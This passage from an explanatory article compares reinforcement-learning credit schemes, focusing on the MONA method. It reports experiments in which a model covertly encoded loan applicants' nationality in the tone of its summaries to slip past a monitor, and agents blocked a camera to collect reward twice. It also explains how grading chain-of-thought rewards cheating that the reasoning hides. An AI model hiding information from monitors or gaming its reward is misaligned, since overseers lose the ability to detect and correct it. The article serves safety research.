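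The second test was about hiding information. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched that decision 70% of the time.

Ordinary training led the model to covertly convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It wrote a favorable summary for a Welsh teacher, describing her debt-to-income ratio as very low. For an English teacher with identical finances, it wrote that her thin margin needed careful consideration. The model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its accuracy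 fell sharply. The MONA model's accuracy did not change, and its score was about the highest possible without using nationality.

The monitor contributed little to this result. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinary model still left nationality out of its text and encoded it in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality. The test is therefore good evidence that withholding later rewards prevented the scheme, but it provides little evidence about the value of the overseer's approval.

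Their third test measured the effect of approval more directly. In a small grid world, an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. The agent could earn the reward twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera and then pushing both blocks into the hole. The researchers calculated approval from the values of a well-behaved policy and added noise.

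The MONA agent with accurate approval put in one block and stopped, while agents that planned further ahead learned to cheat by blocking the camera. With noisier approval, an agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some planning distance let it do so without cheating. MONA therefore doesn't need a perfect overseer, but if the overseer is poor, developers may have to let the agent plan for some later rewards.

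### What MONA requires and what it costs

MONA's approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed why in the loan test. Instead of using the language-model judge, they had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting loan decision as the approval. The hidden signals returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy. Step credit measured from fresh continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd* and VinePPO, depends on outcomes in the same way, so it can't supply this approval.

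MONA can't stop cheating that takes only one step. In the programming test, the model could still read the tests and write code that just returned the expected answers. An agent also has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and combining MONA with better ways of judging. MONA also doesn't remove a tendency to cheat that the model learned in other training.

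The other drawback of MONA is lost capability, since it will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would probably not have learned it. Giving up such moves is a mistake when the reward is as reliable as winning at Go, but when the reward is easy to fool, a strategy that nobody understands may score well only because the score is wrong.

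Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025. The case for it has become stronger since then, because companies have started training agents on longer tasks. But of the three tests of MONA, the two with language models had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three so that a multi-step cheat was available. Nobody can tell from them how much useful ability an agent trained with MONA would lose over a hundred turns of software engineering.

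### Rewarding how the reasoning looks

People can often detect cheating by reading a model's chain of thought, but rewarding reasoning for looking honest can make it less informative. Suppose passing a test earns a reward of 1, honest work passes half the time, and cheating passes 90% of the time. The trainer subtracts 1 whenever the written reasoning admits to cheating. Honest work then earns 0.5 on average and open cheating earns −0.1. Cheating without mentioning it still earns 0.9, so training favors cheating that the chain of thought doesn't reveal.

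In 2026, OpenAI recommended against this kind of grading. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also tell developers to avoid rewarding models for exploiting their tests, which would reduce models' incentive to hide their reasoning.

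Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that graders accidentally read the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood, an independent AI safety organization, assessed OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged people's ability to monitor the models, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. So the damage isn't inevitable, at least when the grading is limited and accidental. A trainer who deliberately rewarded the appearance of honesty would apply much more pressure.

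OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that during training and again before deployment, the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior. It gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this intention out.

The guideline conflicts with the usual form of process supervision, in which a judge reads the reasoning and scores each line. Developers could still judge tool calls, code and explanations written for users, and MONA's overseer could approve actions without seeing the private reasoning behind them. Less obviously, a critic trained only on outcomes could also influence how the reasoning looks when λ is low, because it takes the reasoning as input, even though it isn't trained to check for honest wording.

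### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it reinforces | Typical failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform outcome credit | Whatever is more common in successful attempts | Shortcuts that fool the checker; lucky habits while data are few | Strong in language models; doubtful in Skinner's pigeons |
| Changes in a forecast | Steps and cues that raise the forecast | Pursuing signs of success that don't cause it | Strong for conditioned reinforcers in animals; untested for habits learned from critics |
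| Step labels | Steps the judge approves | Padding and convincing errors; less informative reasoning if the judge rewards its appearance | Strong for padding; mixed for harm to monitoring |
| Looking back from the outcome | Events that precede success more often than chance | Crediting or blaming a bystander, such as harmless saccharin | Strong for taste aversion; limited in language models |
| MONA | Steps the overseer expects to help | Single-step cheats; missing good strategies that nobody foresees | Promising, from three small tests designed for the purpose |
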